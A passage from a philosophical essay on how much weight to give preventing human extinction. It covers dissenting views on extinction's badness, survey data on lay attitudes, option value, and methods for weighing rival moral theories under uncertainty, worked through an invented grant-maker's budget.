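*On becoming extinct* (Lenman, 2002) defends the milder view that, from an impersonal standpoint, it doesn't matter exactly when humanity disappears. Humanity can't last forever, because the universe will eventually become too cold and dark for life. Some generation will be the last and will see its projects cut short. Postponing extinction only shifts this misfortune onto other people.

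One might object to Lenman that everyone has to die at some time, yet it is still worse to die at 20 than at 80. But a person who lives to 80 has the extra sixty years herself, whereas a longer human history consists mostly of years in the lives of other people, who would otherwise never have existed. So Lenman's argument depends on whether additional good lives make the world better. On the total view they do, so the timing of extinction matters enormously, and Lenman gives people who already accept that view no new reason to abandon it.

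Lenman doesn't think people should be indifferent to extinction. He compares the wish for successors to the wish for children, which is a reasonable part of a good life but should give way if the children would suffer badly. Handfield adds that a generation facing extinction always gains by postponing it, and nobody loses, because the later generation that becomes the last would not otherwise have existed. People will always have this reason to continue, even if their descendants would have wretched lives. Handfield expects that some future generation will face a conflict between its own attachments, which favour going on, and an impartial duty to end the species.

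Trisel thinks even people's own projects depend less on later generations than philosophers suppose. People finish most of what they set out to do, such as getting married or writing a book, within their lifetimes, and he thinks it unwise to judge an achievement's significance by how long it lasts. This seems right about many private goals but less convincing about Scheffler's example of cancer research.

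It is still important to prevent extinction soon, since a catastrophe this century would kill people who want to live. But someone who agrees with Lenman would give the grant-maker no credit for the millions of years that might follow.

### Damage to other species

Some people would welcome human extinction for the sake of other living things. The philosopher Paul Taylor held that humans belong to Earth's community of life on the same terms as its other members, and thought the community would probably be better off without us. Arne Naess, a founder of the deep ecology movement, also believed that all forms of life have an equal right "to live and blossom", but he did not conclude that humanity should end. Todd May, who is more concerned with suffering, thinks we should take seriously the idea that extinction would be desirable, because people torment so many animals and will probably continue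 to.

The argument requires three premises: that other living things matter in their own right, that people will go on harming them, and that this harm outweighs everything good about human survival. The third is the hardest to defend, partly because we know so little about how good or bad animals' lives are. American farms raised nearly nine billion chickens for meat in 2007. Knutsson reports that two experts scored the lifetime welfare of farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. One gave these chickens 3 and the other gave them −8. Multiplied by nine billion, the total is either 27 billion or −72 billion. Both experts thought that caged laying hens have very bad lives, and scored them −8 and −7.

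Mogensen describes a version of the total view that could be used to reject the third premise. It measures welfare in two dimensions, one for higher goods such as autonomy and scientific understanding and one for lower goods such as physical comfort. Any gain in higher goods outweighs any loss of lower ones. If a chicken's life is only slightly bad, and only in the lower dimension, no number of chickens can outweigh the best human lives. This supports human survival, but it also implies that a single excellent human life would justify any number of these bad chicken lives, which is hard to accept.

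Even someone who accepts all three premises need not want humanity to end, since people could stop farming animals and give land back to wildlife. How extinction comes about also matters. An engineered pandemic would probably spare most other species, because pathogens don't spread easily between distant relatives, but a nuclear war that blocked out the sunlight would not. Rozendal (2019) notes in a philosophy thesis, *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, that a superintelligent AI could transform its environment so much that people could no longer live in it. Few other species would do well there, so an ecocentric grant-maker has her own reason to fund E. And if humans have the same standing as other living things, they have an equal claim not to be killed.

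### What people think when asked

Few people outside philosophy think extinction would be good, but most don't share Parfit's view of it. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports studies with 2,507 participants in total in Britain and the United States. In a preliminary study of 183 Americans, 78% called extinction bad, and most felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent it.

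In the main studies, participants ranked a version of Parfit's three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference between the first and second or between the second and third was greater. The researchers counted people as finding extinction uniquely bad if they chose the latter. Other participants saw altered versions of the question.

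| Version of the question | Found extinction uniquely bad, Britain | Found extinction uniquely bad, US |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people, no further information | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| As the first, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors recover and enjoy a very long and far better future | 77% | 67% |

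The American result for sterilisation did not differ significantly from the result for the basic question. Among Oxford students, the share who found extinction uniquely bad rose from 37% on the basic question to 77% when the question described an excellent future. A small group committed to reducing existential risk answered quite differently from the public, and 86% of them found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting.

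Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long-term consequences. Reminding participants of those consequences changed many answers, but the majority who didn't find extinction uniquely bad when asked the basic question are not necessarily mistaken. Someone who counts only living people would give that answer however long they reflected, as they would with Parfit's original numbers. Even when an excellent future was guaranteed, about a quarter of the British participants and a third of the Americans didn't find extinction uniquely bad.

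Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, later asked people in the United States and China directly about the priority of preventing extinction. In three samples, 66% to 70% said that extinction within a century would be bad, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. American participants thought a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average considered even a painless one bad.

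Answers about priority depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When the question mentioned only extinction, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When another group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction at 5% and said it would have to be 30% to deserve the highest priority. The Chinese medians were 15% and 40%.

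Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's minds. They asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the median probability they required for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it didn't affect how they prioritised extinction against other problems. Training participants in expected value for 10 to 15 minutes didn't affect this either. People may have failed to apply what they had learned, or they may care about present needs for reasons the questions missed. Either way, most of the public accept that there is reason to prevent extinction without ranking it above everything else.

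### Whether survival keeps the choice open

Someone who takes the dissenting views seriously but isn't convinced by them may still have a reason to prevent extinction, because extinction can't be reversed. If humanity survives, later people can learn whether it is good that humanity continues and, as William MacAskill points out, could still let it go extinct if it isn't. Nick Bostrom and MacAskill have both used this argument, which appeals to option value, the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more.

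Suppose that humanity's future is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100, and that extinction is worth 0. If nobody learns which future it is, the expected value of survival is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0, the same as extinction. If later people always recognise a bad future and stop it before it does any harm, the expected value rises to 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. If they manage this only half the time, there is still a one-in-four chance of −100, and the expected value is 50 − 25 = 25.

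Later people could also end a good future by mistake. Let *q* be the probability that they stop a future that is bad, and *m* the probability that they stop one that is good. The expected value of survival is then

50(1 − *m*) − 50(1 − *q*) = 50(*q* − *m*)

If they stop half the bad futures and a fifth of the good ones, survival is worth 15. If they are as likely to stop a good future as a bad one, the option is worth nothing.

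The result also depends on how likely bad futures are and how bad they would be. If 60% of futures are bad, survival is better than extinction only if people stop more than a third of the bad ones, even if they never stop a good one. If good and bad futures are equally likely but a bad one is ten times as bad as a good one is good, as some theories that focus on suffering may imply, people have to stop more than nine in ten of the bad ones.

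Rozendal argues that keeping options open is worth little because successors must be both able and motivated to change course. A wise, altruistic and well-coordinated civilisation could recognise and stop a bad future, but it would be unlikely to have one. Suppose that 50 of 100 possible futures are good and 50 are bad, and that successors are able and motivated in 45 of the good futures but only 5 of the bad ones. They would stop 5 bad futures, rather than the 25 they would stop if they were equally likely to be able and motivated in good and bad futures, so survival is worth correspondingly less.

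This objection is weaker if the future is bad because of an honest mistake. A kind and capable civilisation might discover that its farms or computers contain vast numbers of suffering minds, and end the suffering. Rozendal's argument applies better to futures made bad by cruelty or by rival powers that can't agree to stop. Rozendal also doubts that people will learn what they need to know in time, since philosophers still disagree about how to value populations of different sizes, and every known theory has implications that many of them find unacceptable.

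Stopping a bad future may also be wrong if it requires killing people. Humanity could end without violence if everyone agreed to have no more children, but some people would probably refuse, and the others would have to force them. In most cases it would be better to change how people live than to end humanity. Some dissenters also think that waiting to learn more does harm. On Benatar's view, everyone born in the meantime is harmed by being born, so option value gives a reason to wait to someone who is unsure about his view, but hardly any to someone who is certain of it.

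The argument also applies to outcomes other than extinction. A permanent dictatorship could leave people alive but unable to change course, so anyone who wants to keep options open should oppose it too. Before accepting MacAskill and Assadi's authoritarian world government, someone who cares about option value would have to consider how much freedom it would leave people to reconsider, as well as how many people it would save.

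Option value also does not make preventing extinction a lexical priority. Suppose a grant to E raises the chance of survival by one in 1,000. The grant is worth 0.05 if successors always stop bad futures, 0.025 if they stop half of them, and 0.005 if they stop a tenth. If spending the same money on P would be worth 0.01 on the same scale, the grant-maker should choose E in the first two cases and P in the last. The total view could give E a much higher value, but the possibility of learning gives no further reason to accept that view.

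Rozendal offers pessimists another reason to reduce some extinction risks. Wars and natural disasters that threaten extinction are more likely to leave survivors than to kill everyone, and the future after such a catastrophe would probably be worse than the future without it. Preventing these catastrophes can therefore be good even if survival itself is not. This reason applies less clearly to AI, which could cause extinction more directly and could also lead to futures far better or far worse than extinction. A grant-maker who doubts that survival is good should therefore check whether the work she funds under E would also make the worst of those futures less likely.

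## Putting rival moral theories on one scale

The grant-maker now has several theories that value E and P for different reasons. To decide how much each theory should count, she may need to know how much is at stake according to each, and it isn't obvious that anyone can measure this the same way for all of them.

### The budget example

The table below gives her credence in four theories and what a unit of her money achieves according to each. The numbers are invented. For simplicity, the value of a unit doesn't change with how much she has already spent.

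| Theory | Credence | Value of each unit to E | Value of each unit to P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 0.25 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Present-people view | 0.20 | 3 | 2 |
| Justice-centred deontology | 0.35 | 1 | 5 |
| Heritage and virtue view | 0.20 | 4 | 2 |

The present-people view is the person-affecting view from earlier, on which E matters only because extinction would kill people now alive. All four theories value E, and only deontology ranks P higher, because her foundation owes redress to victims. The example leaves out views on which extinction would be good.

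### Why rankings are not enough

If the grant-maker knew only how each theory ranked E and P, she could add up the credences on each side and get 0.65 for E and 0.35 for P. But she would be ignoring that a unit does a thousand times as much good in E as in P on the total view, and only one and a half times as much on the present-people view.

A rule that weighs stakes depends on the size of these differences in value. MacAskill and colleagues explain how to measure them within a single theory. Suppose a theory ranks A above B and B above C, and treats B for certain as being as good as an even chance of A or C. Then the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C. Such comparisons give an interval scale, like the Celsius scale, on which the sizes of differences can be compared but the zero point and the size of a degree are conventions.

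She can therefore multiply every number in a row by 1,000 without changing the theory. Deontology with the values 1,000 and 5,000 ranks the options in the same order, and with the same relative gaps, as deontology with 1 and 5. But the multiplication can change the result when she adds up the rows. With the original numbers, the three theories that favour E contribute 0.25 × 999 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.20 × 2, or about 250 per unit, and deontology contributes 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 for P. Multiplying the deontology row by 1,000 raises its contribution to 1,400, so P wins, as it would with any multiplier above about 179.

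*Making decisions under moral uncertainty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that two moral theories are comparable, roughly, if there is a consistent, non-arbitrary "exchange rate" between their units. We can convert Celsius into Fahrenheit, for example, because both scales measure the same freezing and boiling points. Economists have a similar problem finding a common scale for different people's preferences. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) points out that we can't tell from Alice's and Bob's preferences alone whether the difference between coffee and tea matters twice as much to her as the difference between beer and vodka does to him.

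Finding an exchange rate between a rights violation and a sum of well-being is especially hard. A utilitarian can measure how bad a fraud is by how much it reduces people's well-being. A deontologist thinks that the fraud also violates a right, which need not be equivalent to any amount of well-being. Even if she holds that violating the right is permissible when it saves a thousand lives, we learn only how she weighs rights against lives, not whether saving a life matters more on her theory than on the utilitarian's.

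Theories that are much more alike can also be hard to compare. Unlike utilitarians, prioritarians give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a drug that gives someone nine more years, and a prioritarian who values a life by the square root of its length. For a 16-year-old, the drug adds 9 units of value on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism. For a 64-year-old, it adds 9 and about 0.54. If saving a life has the same value on both theories, one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 17 in the second.

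### Theories that share a principle

Comparison is easier when theories disagree about only one thing. The total view and the present-people view can agree on how much a living person's well-being matters and differ only on whether possible future people count too. If P helps only living people, it should have the same value on both views. The grant-maker can make the two values equal by doubling the total view's row to 2,000 and 2.

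On this scale, the total view has far more influence than the present-people view. MacAskill and colleagues accept this but deny that it is evidence against the comparison. Before the first atomic test, Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had checked, that possibility would have dominated any calculation about whether to go ahead, but it would have been absurd to conclude from this that destroying the planet wouldn't be so bad.

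In *Intertheoretic value comparison*, Tarsney (2018) argues that shared principles often allow precise comparisons between theories of the same class. He concludes that the difficulty of comparing theories such as Kantianism and utilitarianism is not a general argument against hedging between moral views. But the grant-maker still needs a way to compare the views in her first two rows with deontology and the heritage view, which may share no such principle with them.

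### A universal scale

MacAskill and colleagues think theories can share a scale even if they have no principles in common. They compare choiceworthiness to mass. Some philosophers hold that facts about mass are fundamentally facts about how objects compare, such as one being heavier than another. On this view, a universe in which everything had twice its actual mass would be no different from ours. Others hold that each object has an amount of mass independent of such comparisons, so the two universes would differ.

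MacAskill and colleagues take the second position about choiceworthiness. Funding P has a certain amount of choiceworthiness if deontology is true, and a certain amount of the same property if the total view is true. Moral theories are therefore competing accounts of one quantity, just as two physical theories can assign different masses to the same particle.

This would mean that the grant-maker's question has an answer, but she would still have to find it. For that, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the usual methods of ethics, which are intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments. They offer their account only on the assumption that there are real moral properties for theories to describe.

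### Same verdicts, larger stakes

If theories make claims about absolute amounts, two theories can imply the same choices in every case and still differ in how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues call the one with larger stakes an amplified version of the other. In their example, Sophie believes that her friends' well-being matters more than strangers'. Suppose a friend's counts for 10 and a stranger's for 1. She then comes to believe that everyone counts equally. She might decide that friendship adds no moral value, so that everyone counts for 1, or she might decide to regard everyone as she used to regard her friends, so that everyone counts for 10.

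Sophie would make the same choices on either view, but different feelings would be fitting. On the first view, her friends matter less than she thought, so she has lost something. On the second, she might feel a new connection with people she has never met. Which view she should hold depends partly on why she changed her mind. The first is more natural if she was attracted by the simplicity of impartial ethics, and the second if she was struck by how arbitrary it is that she is close to some people and not others.

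Amplified theories make the grant-maker's problem harder, because "justice-centred deontology" now stands for infinitely many theories. One has the values 1 and 5, another 1,000 and 5,000, and she has to divide her credence of 0.35 among them. Suppose she gives half of it to the original version, a quarter to a version with twice the stakes, an eighth to one with four times the stakes, and so on. The average stakes, as a multiple of the original, are then

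1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 4 + … = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + …

This sum grows without limit. She can keep it finite by letting her credence fall faster as the stakes rise, but she needs a reason to choose one rate over another.

MacAskill and colleagues think some of our intuitions help. For example, it would be odd to believe in a form of prioritarianism on which an extra year of healthy life for someone in a rich country mattered a million times as much as it does on utilitarianism. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts that such intuitions are enough. We usually choose between moral theories by their verdicts, explanations and simplicity, and a theory and its amplified versions do about equally well on all three. That leaves only raw intuition, and Baker denies that it can rule out every version with enormous stakes. If contractualism is true, for instance, it might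 just be incredibly important to treat people in ways we can justify to each of them.

Even a little credence in such a theory can change the result. If she gives a thousandth of her credence in deontology to a version with a million times the stakes, that version alone contributes 0.00035 × 4,000,000 = 1,400 for P, more than the 250 for E. An amplified total view could reverse the result again, so without some limit on amplification, the answer depends on which theory she is willing to amplify most, which is a form of fanaticism.

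### Giving theories equal say

She could instead accept that some theories share no unit and give each theory influence in proportion to her credence in it. MacAskill and colleagues call this the principle of equal say, and they use the total and average views to show why it is needed. The total view determines almost every real decision about population if we assume that the two views agree about the value of a benefit in a world with only one person, while the average view does if we assume that they agree in a world of 10^100 people. Without a fact about how the theories compare, either assumption is biased.

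Ted Lockhart proposed treating each theory's best option as equally good and each theory's worst option as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives too much influence to theories that put nearly every option at the top or bottom of the scale. Suppose someone has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a utilitarian theory on which the worst possible act is forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. If we apply Lockhart's method to all possible choices, lying is as bad on the first theory as that act is on the second. On this method, she should refuse to lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her credence in the ban were only 0.000001%.

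They prefer variance normalization, which makes the values of the options equally spread out on every theory. It works as follows:

1. For each theory, find the average value of the options.
2. Find the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from that average.
3. Subtract the average from each option's value and divide by the standard deviation.
4. Multiply the results by the credence in the theory, and add them up for each option.

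Suppose the grant-maker must give all 100 units to either E or P. On the total view, these options are worth 100,000 and 100. The average is 50,050 and each option is 49,950 away from it, so E scores 1 and P scores −1. On deontology, they are worth 100 and 500, so E scores −1 and P scores 1. The gap between the options is 2 on every theory, and E wins by 0.65 to 0.35. Letting her split the money doesn't change this, because the value of a unit is constant, so any split falls between the two extremes.

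If the present-people view's values changed from 3 and 2 to 2 and 3, P would win by 0.55 to 0.45. A difference of one point per unit would redirect the whole budget, but the value of E on the total view could fall from 1,000 to 2 or rise to 10^20 without changing the result. With only two options, variance normalization just adds up the credences on each side, which the grant-maker could have done from the rankings alone.

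The strength of a theory's reasons can matter when there are more options. Suppose there is also a joint project that tests AI systems both for catastrophic dangers and for discriminatory decisions. Each unit spent on it is worth 700 on the total view, 2.5 on the present-people view, 4.5 on deontology and 3.5 on the heritage view. With the original values for E and P, the normalized scores are:

| Theory | All to E | All to P | All to the joint project |
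|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 1.03 | −1.35 | 0.32 |
| Present-people view | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0.00 |
| Justice-centred deontology | −1.40 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Heritage and virtue view | 0.98 | −1.37 | 0.39 |
| Total, weighted by credence | 0.21 | −0.56 | 0.35 |

The joint project wins although every theory ranks it second, largely because deontology puts it close to P and far above E.

MacAskill and colleagues give two arguments for equalizing the variance rather than some other measure. First, a theory on which all options are equally good has no influence on a decision, so we can measure a theory's influence by its distance from complete indifference. If we treat the options' values as coordinates in space, that distance is proportional to the standard deviation. Second, they consider how much a theory gains, by its own standards, from a tiny increase in one's credence in it, and show that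 a suitable version of this test also leads to variance. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, written by someone who worked with them on the problem, is less favorable and says that "in a certain sense, this work failed".

The result can depend on an option that nobody would choose. Replace the joint project with one that the present-people and heritage views treat as a disaster, worth −100 per unit, and that the other two theories place midway between E and P. The totals are now 0.17 for E, 0.40 for P and −0.57 for the disastrous project. P overtakes E, although the values of E and P have not changed on any theory. This happens because the disaster accounts for nearly all the variation on two of the theories that favour E, so the difference between E and P on those theories adds little to the totals. Calculating the variance over every conceivable option, instead of those available, would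 avoid this problem, but nobody could do the calculation. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to use the available options.

### Whether equal say ignores the stakes

Baker objects that giving theories equal influence ignores real differences in how much is at stake. Someone might have equal credence in Peter Singer's ethics, on which well-off people must make great sacrifices to help those in need, and in Dudeism, a self-styled religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski*, on which people should take it easy. Baker thinks this person should devote far more of her resources to helping others than to bowling and drinking White Russians, but normalization gives Dudeism as much influence as Singer's ethics.

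Defenders can reply that the example relies on a comparison between the two theories. MacAskill and colleagues recommend equal say only where no such comparison exists. If Singer's demands are weightier than Dudeism's advice, the theories share a scale and she should use it.

They also reject the idea that theories with equal variance have equal stakes. In one of their examples, Meursault stops believing first that art has value, then that other people's interests matter, and finally that his own happiness does. It makes sense to say that less and less is at stake for him. But if we equalized the variance at each stage, his remaining values would seem to become more important until he lost the last one. In the budget example, the present-people view would likewise keep its full influence if its values were 2.0001 and 2, and lose it all if they were 2 and 2.

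This reply deals with Singer and Dudeism, but it means that she can't use equal say to escape a theory just because its stakes are enormous. The total view's 1,000 may decide the outcome if that view shares a scale with the others, but otherwise it has no effect in a straight choice between E and P. Baker doubts that a rule based on averaging values can be sensitive to stakes without sometimes letting very unlikely theories decide the outcome.

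The grant-maker may also find that only some of her theories are comparable. MacAskill and colleagues suggest calculating a single variance for each group of theories that share a scale. Suppose the present-people view now favors P, with values of 2 for E and 3 for P, and shares a scale with the total view. P should have the same value on both, so the total view's values become 3,000 for E and 3 for P. The standard deviation of all four numbers is about 1,298. The gap between E and P is then 2,997/1,298, or about 2.3, on the total view and less than 0.001 on the present-people view, while it is still 2 on each of the others. E gets 0.25 × 2.3 + 0.20 × 2, or about 0.98, and P gets 0.35 × 2 = 0.70 plus a negligible amount from the present-people view. E therefore wins, whereas P won when she normalized the four theories separately.

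## Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

When moral theories share a scale, MacAskill and colleagues think the grant-maker should treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. In their view, she should work out how choiceworthy each option is on each theory, average the results weighted by her credence in each theory, and choose the option with the highest average. This rule can rank preventing extinction far above other aims even if most of her credence is in theories that don't rank it that way.

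### The formula and the budget example

For an option *A* and theories numbered 1 to *k*, expected choiceworthiness is

*EC*(*A*) = *p*₁ × *c*₁(*A*) + *p*₂ × *c*₂(*A*) + … + *p*ₖ × *c*ₖ(*A*)

where *p*₁ is her credence in theory 1 and *c*₁(*A*) is the choiceworthiness of *A* on that theory.

MacAskill and colleagues defend giving probabilities to moral claims against the objection that moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise. They reply that mathematical truths couldn't have been otherwise either, but someone who hasn't worked out the 1,000th decimal digit of π should be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is a 7. People also can't always tell which kind of doubt they have. A diner who is unsure whether chickens are persons may not know whether she is unsure about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be strange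 if she had to find out which before deciding what to eat.

If the numbers in the budget example are already on a common scale, each theory contributes the following amounts per unit of money.

| Theory | Credence | Contribution to E | Contribution to P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 0.25 | 250.00 | 0.25 |
| Present-people view | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Justice-centred deontology | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.75 |
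| Heritage and virtue view | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 251.75 | 2.80 |

She should therefore give all 100 units to E, almost entirely because of the total view, which she thinks is probably false. Without that view's contribution to the scores, P would lead E by 2.55 to 1.75.

E comes first unless her credence in the total view is nearly zero. Suppose that credence is *t* and the other three credences stay in their present proportions. On the total view, E is better than P by 999 per unit, while on the other three theories P is better by an average of 0.8/0.75, or about 1.07. E therefore comes first if 999*t* is greater than 1.07(1 − *t*), which is true whenever *t* exceeds about 0.11%.

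This is still not lexical priority. A unit spent on E is worth about 90 times as much as a unit spent on P, so if she found a way to do 100 times as much good with P on every theory, she should give everything to P instead. She should also divide the money if the first units spent on each aim do the most good. Suppose that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the money spent on an aim adds the same amount of value. If she gives *x* units to E, she should maximize

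251.75 ln(*x*) + 2.8 ln(100 − *x*)

The next unit is worth 251.75/*x* in E and 2.8/(100 − *x*) in P. These are equal when E gets about 98.9 units and P about 1.1. Under lexical priority, P would get nothing as long as more money for E still lowered the risk of extinction.

The split depends heavily on the invented figure of 1,000. In Thorstad's model, if the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, preventing extinction is worth only about six times as much on the total view as on the present-people view, which counts only people now alive. Replacing 1,000 with 18, six times the present-people view's 3, gives scores of 6.25 for E and 2.8 for P, and with logarithmic returns the split is about 69 to 31. The grant-maker could therefore go from giving extinction prevention overwhelming weight to giving it partial weight by becoming more pessimistic about the safety of later centuries, without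 changing her rule or her credences.

### Why large populations dominate

In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) show that the total view also dominates in other kinds of examples. They consider people who are unsure which theory correctly ranks populations as better or worse, and who maximize expected value across those theories. In one of their cases, a generation can make itself slightly better off in a way that slightly raises the probability of extinction.

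Let *q* be the added probability of extinction, *n* the number of people who would otherwise live in the future, *w* their average well-being, and *b* the total benefit to the present generation. On the total view, playing safe is better by *qnw* − *b*, which grows without limit as *n* grows. Some rival theories favour taking the risk, but only by a limited amount. If only people now alive count, the advantage of taking the risk is *b*, however many future people there are. On the average view, the advantage can't exceed a fixed difference between averages. It is also limited on theories that give each additional person less value than the one before.

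Let *K* be the highest of these ceilings and *c* the credence in the total view. Playing safe is certain to have the higher expected value if

*c*(*qnw* − *b*) > (1 − *c*)*K*

For any *c* above zero, this is true if *n* is large enough. Someone with a tenth of the credence in the total view needs roughly ten times as many future people to reach the same ranking. The exchange rate between the theories affects how large *n* has to be, but such an *n* always exists if the rate doesn't itself change with the size of the population.

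The result also requires that the theories assign amounts of value, not just rankings, and that they can compare every pair of outcomes without going in circles. Greaves and Ord restrict their argument to theories about which outcomes are better, and leave open how it extends to someone who is also unsure about duties and rights. So the result covers the disagreement between the grant-maker's total view and her present-people view, but it doesn't show that the total view must outweigh her justice-centred deontology. If a deontologist thought that neglecting the fraud victims was wrong to a fixed degree, the total view would outweigh that wrong when the population was large enough, but only if the deontologist accepted that the two theories share a scale.

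The result also concerns what happens as populations grow without limit, so Greaves and Ord check whether real populations are large enough. They suppose that humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion people in each century, or 70 trillion future lives. People now alive could give up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being to lower the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. This sacrifice is equivalent to losing 7 million lives, and it saves 700 million in expectation. If the total view and a view that counts only present people give the same weight to a present person's well-being, the total view favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as the other view opposes it. Even someone who thinks the total view is only a fiftieth as likely as its rival should then accept the sacrifice.

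Most of this depends on the assumption that humanity's expected future is a million years. If it were 10,000 years, the 700 million would fall to 7 million, and if it were any shorter, even the total view would oppose the sacrifice. In Thorstad's simplest model, a constant extinction risk of just 1% per century reduces the expected future to 10,000 years. Greaves and Ord regard a million years as conservative, because even a small chance of lasting for hundreds of millions of years raises the average a great deal. They are much less confident about what happens if one normalizes the theories instead. Dominance is then possible only on some methods and in more complicated circumstances.

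### When dominance counts against survival

Strictly speaking, the dominant theory is a mixture of critical-level theories. The total view is the one with a critical level of zero. All these theories can assign unlimited value to large populations, so they all continue to influence expected choiceworthiness as the population grows. Greaves and Ord note that maximizing expected value across several such theories is equivalent to following a single one, whose critical level is the average of theirs, weighted by credence.

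Suppose that someone divides her credence among these theories so that 0.6 goes to a critical level of 0 and 0.4 to a critical level of 5. A future life with well-being *w* then adds

0.6*w* + 0.4(*w* − 5) = *w* − 2

Her effective critical level is 2. A life at 12 adds 10, but a life at 1.5 subtracts 0.5, even though it is a gain on the theory she thinks more likely. A future of 10^20 lives at 1.5 would be a loss of 5 × 10^19. Her reason to prefer extinction grows with the number of such lives, and with enough of them it outweighs all the theories that favour survival by a limited amount.

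Greaves and Ord think it reasonable to suppose that future people's welfare will be well above any plausible effective level, in which case the mixture still favours survival. They accept that it would favour extinction if future lives were mediocre or if someone gave a lot of credence to a very high critical level. Lives might be mediocre in Mogensen's economy of short-lived software minds.

Views that give suffering more weight than happiness can also avoid being outweighed. Greaves and Ord doubted that any serious theory outside the critical-level family would favour taking the risk more and more strongly as the threatened population grew. Rozendal points out that these asymmetric views can do so. Suppose that 90 of every 100 future lives have a well-being of 1 and the other 10 have a well-being of −1. On the total view, each hundred people add 90 − 10 = 80. On a view that gives bad lives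 20 times as much weight as good ones, they add 90 − 200 = −110. If someone has equal credence in the two views, the future is bad in expectation. Multiplying the population by a trillion multiplies both numbers by a trillion, so the expected value stays negative.

The sign can change if she puts the theories on a different common scale. The figure of −110 assumes that a happy life is equally good on both views and that misery is 20 times worse on the asymmetric view. If misery is instead equally bad on both views, a happy life matters only a twentieth as much on the asymmetric view. Each hundred people then add 90/20 − 10 = −5.5 on that view, and the total view's 80 easily outweighs this. The size of the future doesn't help her choose between these scales.

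Even a little credence in such a theory could change the result of the budget example. Suppose the grant-maker moves 0.05 of her credence from the total view to a suffering-focused theory on which P is worth 1 per unit and E does harm.

| Value of each unit to E on the suffering-focused theory | Expected choiceworthiness of E | Expected choiceworthiness of P |
|---|---|---|
| −3,000 | 51.75 | 2.80 |
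| −4,000 | 1.75 | 2.80 |
| −5,000 | −48.25 | 2.80 |

In the middle row, the total view and the suffering-focused theory cancel out exactly, so the theories with modest stakes determine the choice and the whole budget goes to P. In the last row, spending the money on E would be worse than not spending it at all. E might not be harmful even on a suffering-focused theory, since a violent extinction would involve suffering too. But she can't conclude that E comes first just because one theory assigns it enormous value.

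### Fanaticism

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, attributes the rule's main attraction and its main fault to the same feature, its sensitivity to stakes. People wear seat belts although they will probably not crash, and it seems equally sensible to avoid something that is probably permissible but might be a grave wrong. But the rule will also follow a theory that is almost certainly false if the stakes on that theory are large enough.

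In the budget example, if E is worth 1,000 on the total view, that view decides the outcome at any credence above 0.11%. If E were worth a million, any credence above about one in a million would be enough, and at 10^11 the threshold would be about one in 94 billion. Nick Bostrom's case of Pascal's mugging shows how absurd this can become. An unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any amount of value you name in return. You don't believe him, but if you give his story any probability above zero, you can name an amount large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet.

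Greaves and Ord think their cases are more like buying home insurance than like giving in to the mugger. Someone with one-in-a-million credence in the view that it is good to set cats on fire shouldn't let that view guide her. But the total view is a serious theory with many defenders. Greaves and Ord suggest that an honest inquirer should give it and similar theories at least 1% credence, however much she dislikes the repugnant conclusion. By that standard, the total view's influence in the budget example isn't fanatical.

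Greaves and Ord are less comfortable with the rule's implications for imaginary populations. However little credence someone has in critical-level theories, for any population of excellent lives, the rule ranks some larger population higher, even though all the lives in it are barely above her effective critical level. Greaves and Ord find it much more plausible to treat this as evidence against the rule than to accept the ranking. They would modify the rule for extreme cases and keep it elsewhere, just as someone can reject expected-value reasoning in Pascal's mugging and still use it when deciding to insure a house.

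### Baker's case against the proposed cures

Baker begins with someone in almost the grant-maker's position, who splits her credence between a theory that requires her to correct injustices in her community and one that requires her to reduce existential risk. He argues that the usual ways of avoiding fanaticism do not work well for moral uncertainty, even if they work for uncertainty about facts.

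One way is to put an upper limit on how choiceworthy anything can be, but some plausible theories have no such limit. On the total view, one more happy orphan adds as much value in a world of 10^20 people as in a world of ten. Baker agrees with the philosopher Bradley Monton that the importance of a child's well-being doesn't depend on how many other children there are. A philosopher can construct a version of consequentialism with a limit, but this only adds another theory to her list, and her credence in the unlimited version still counts.

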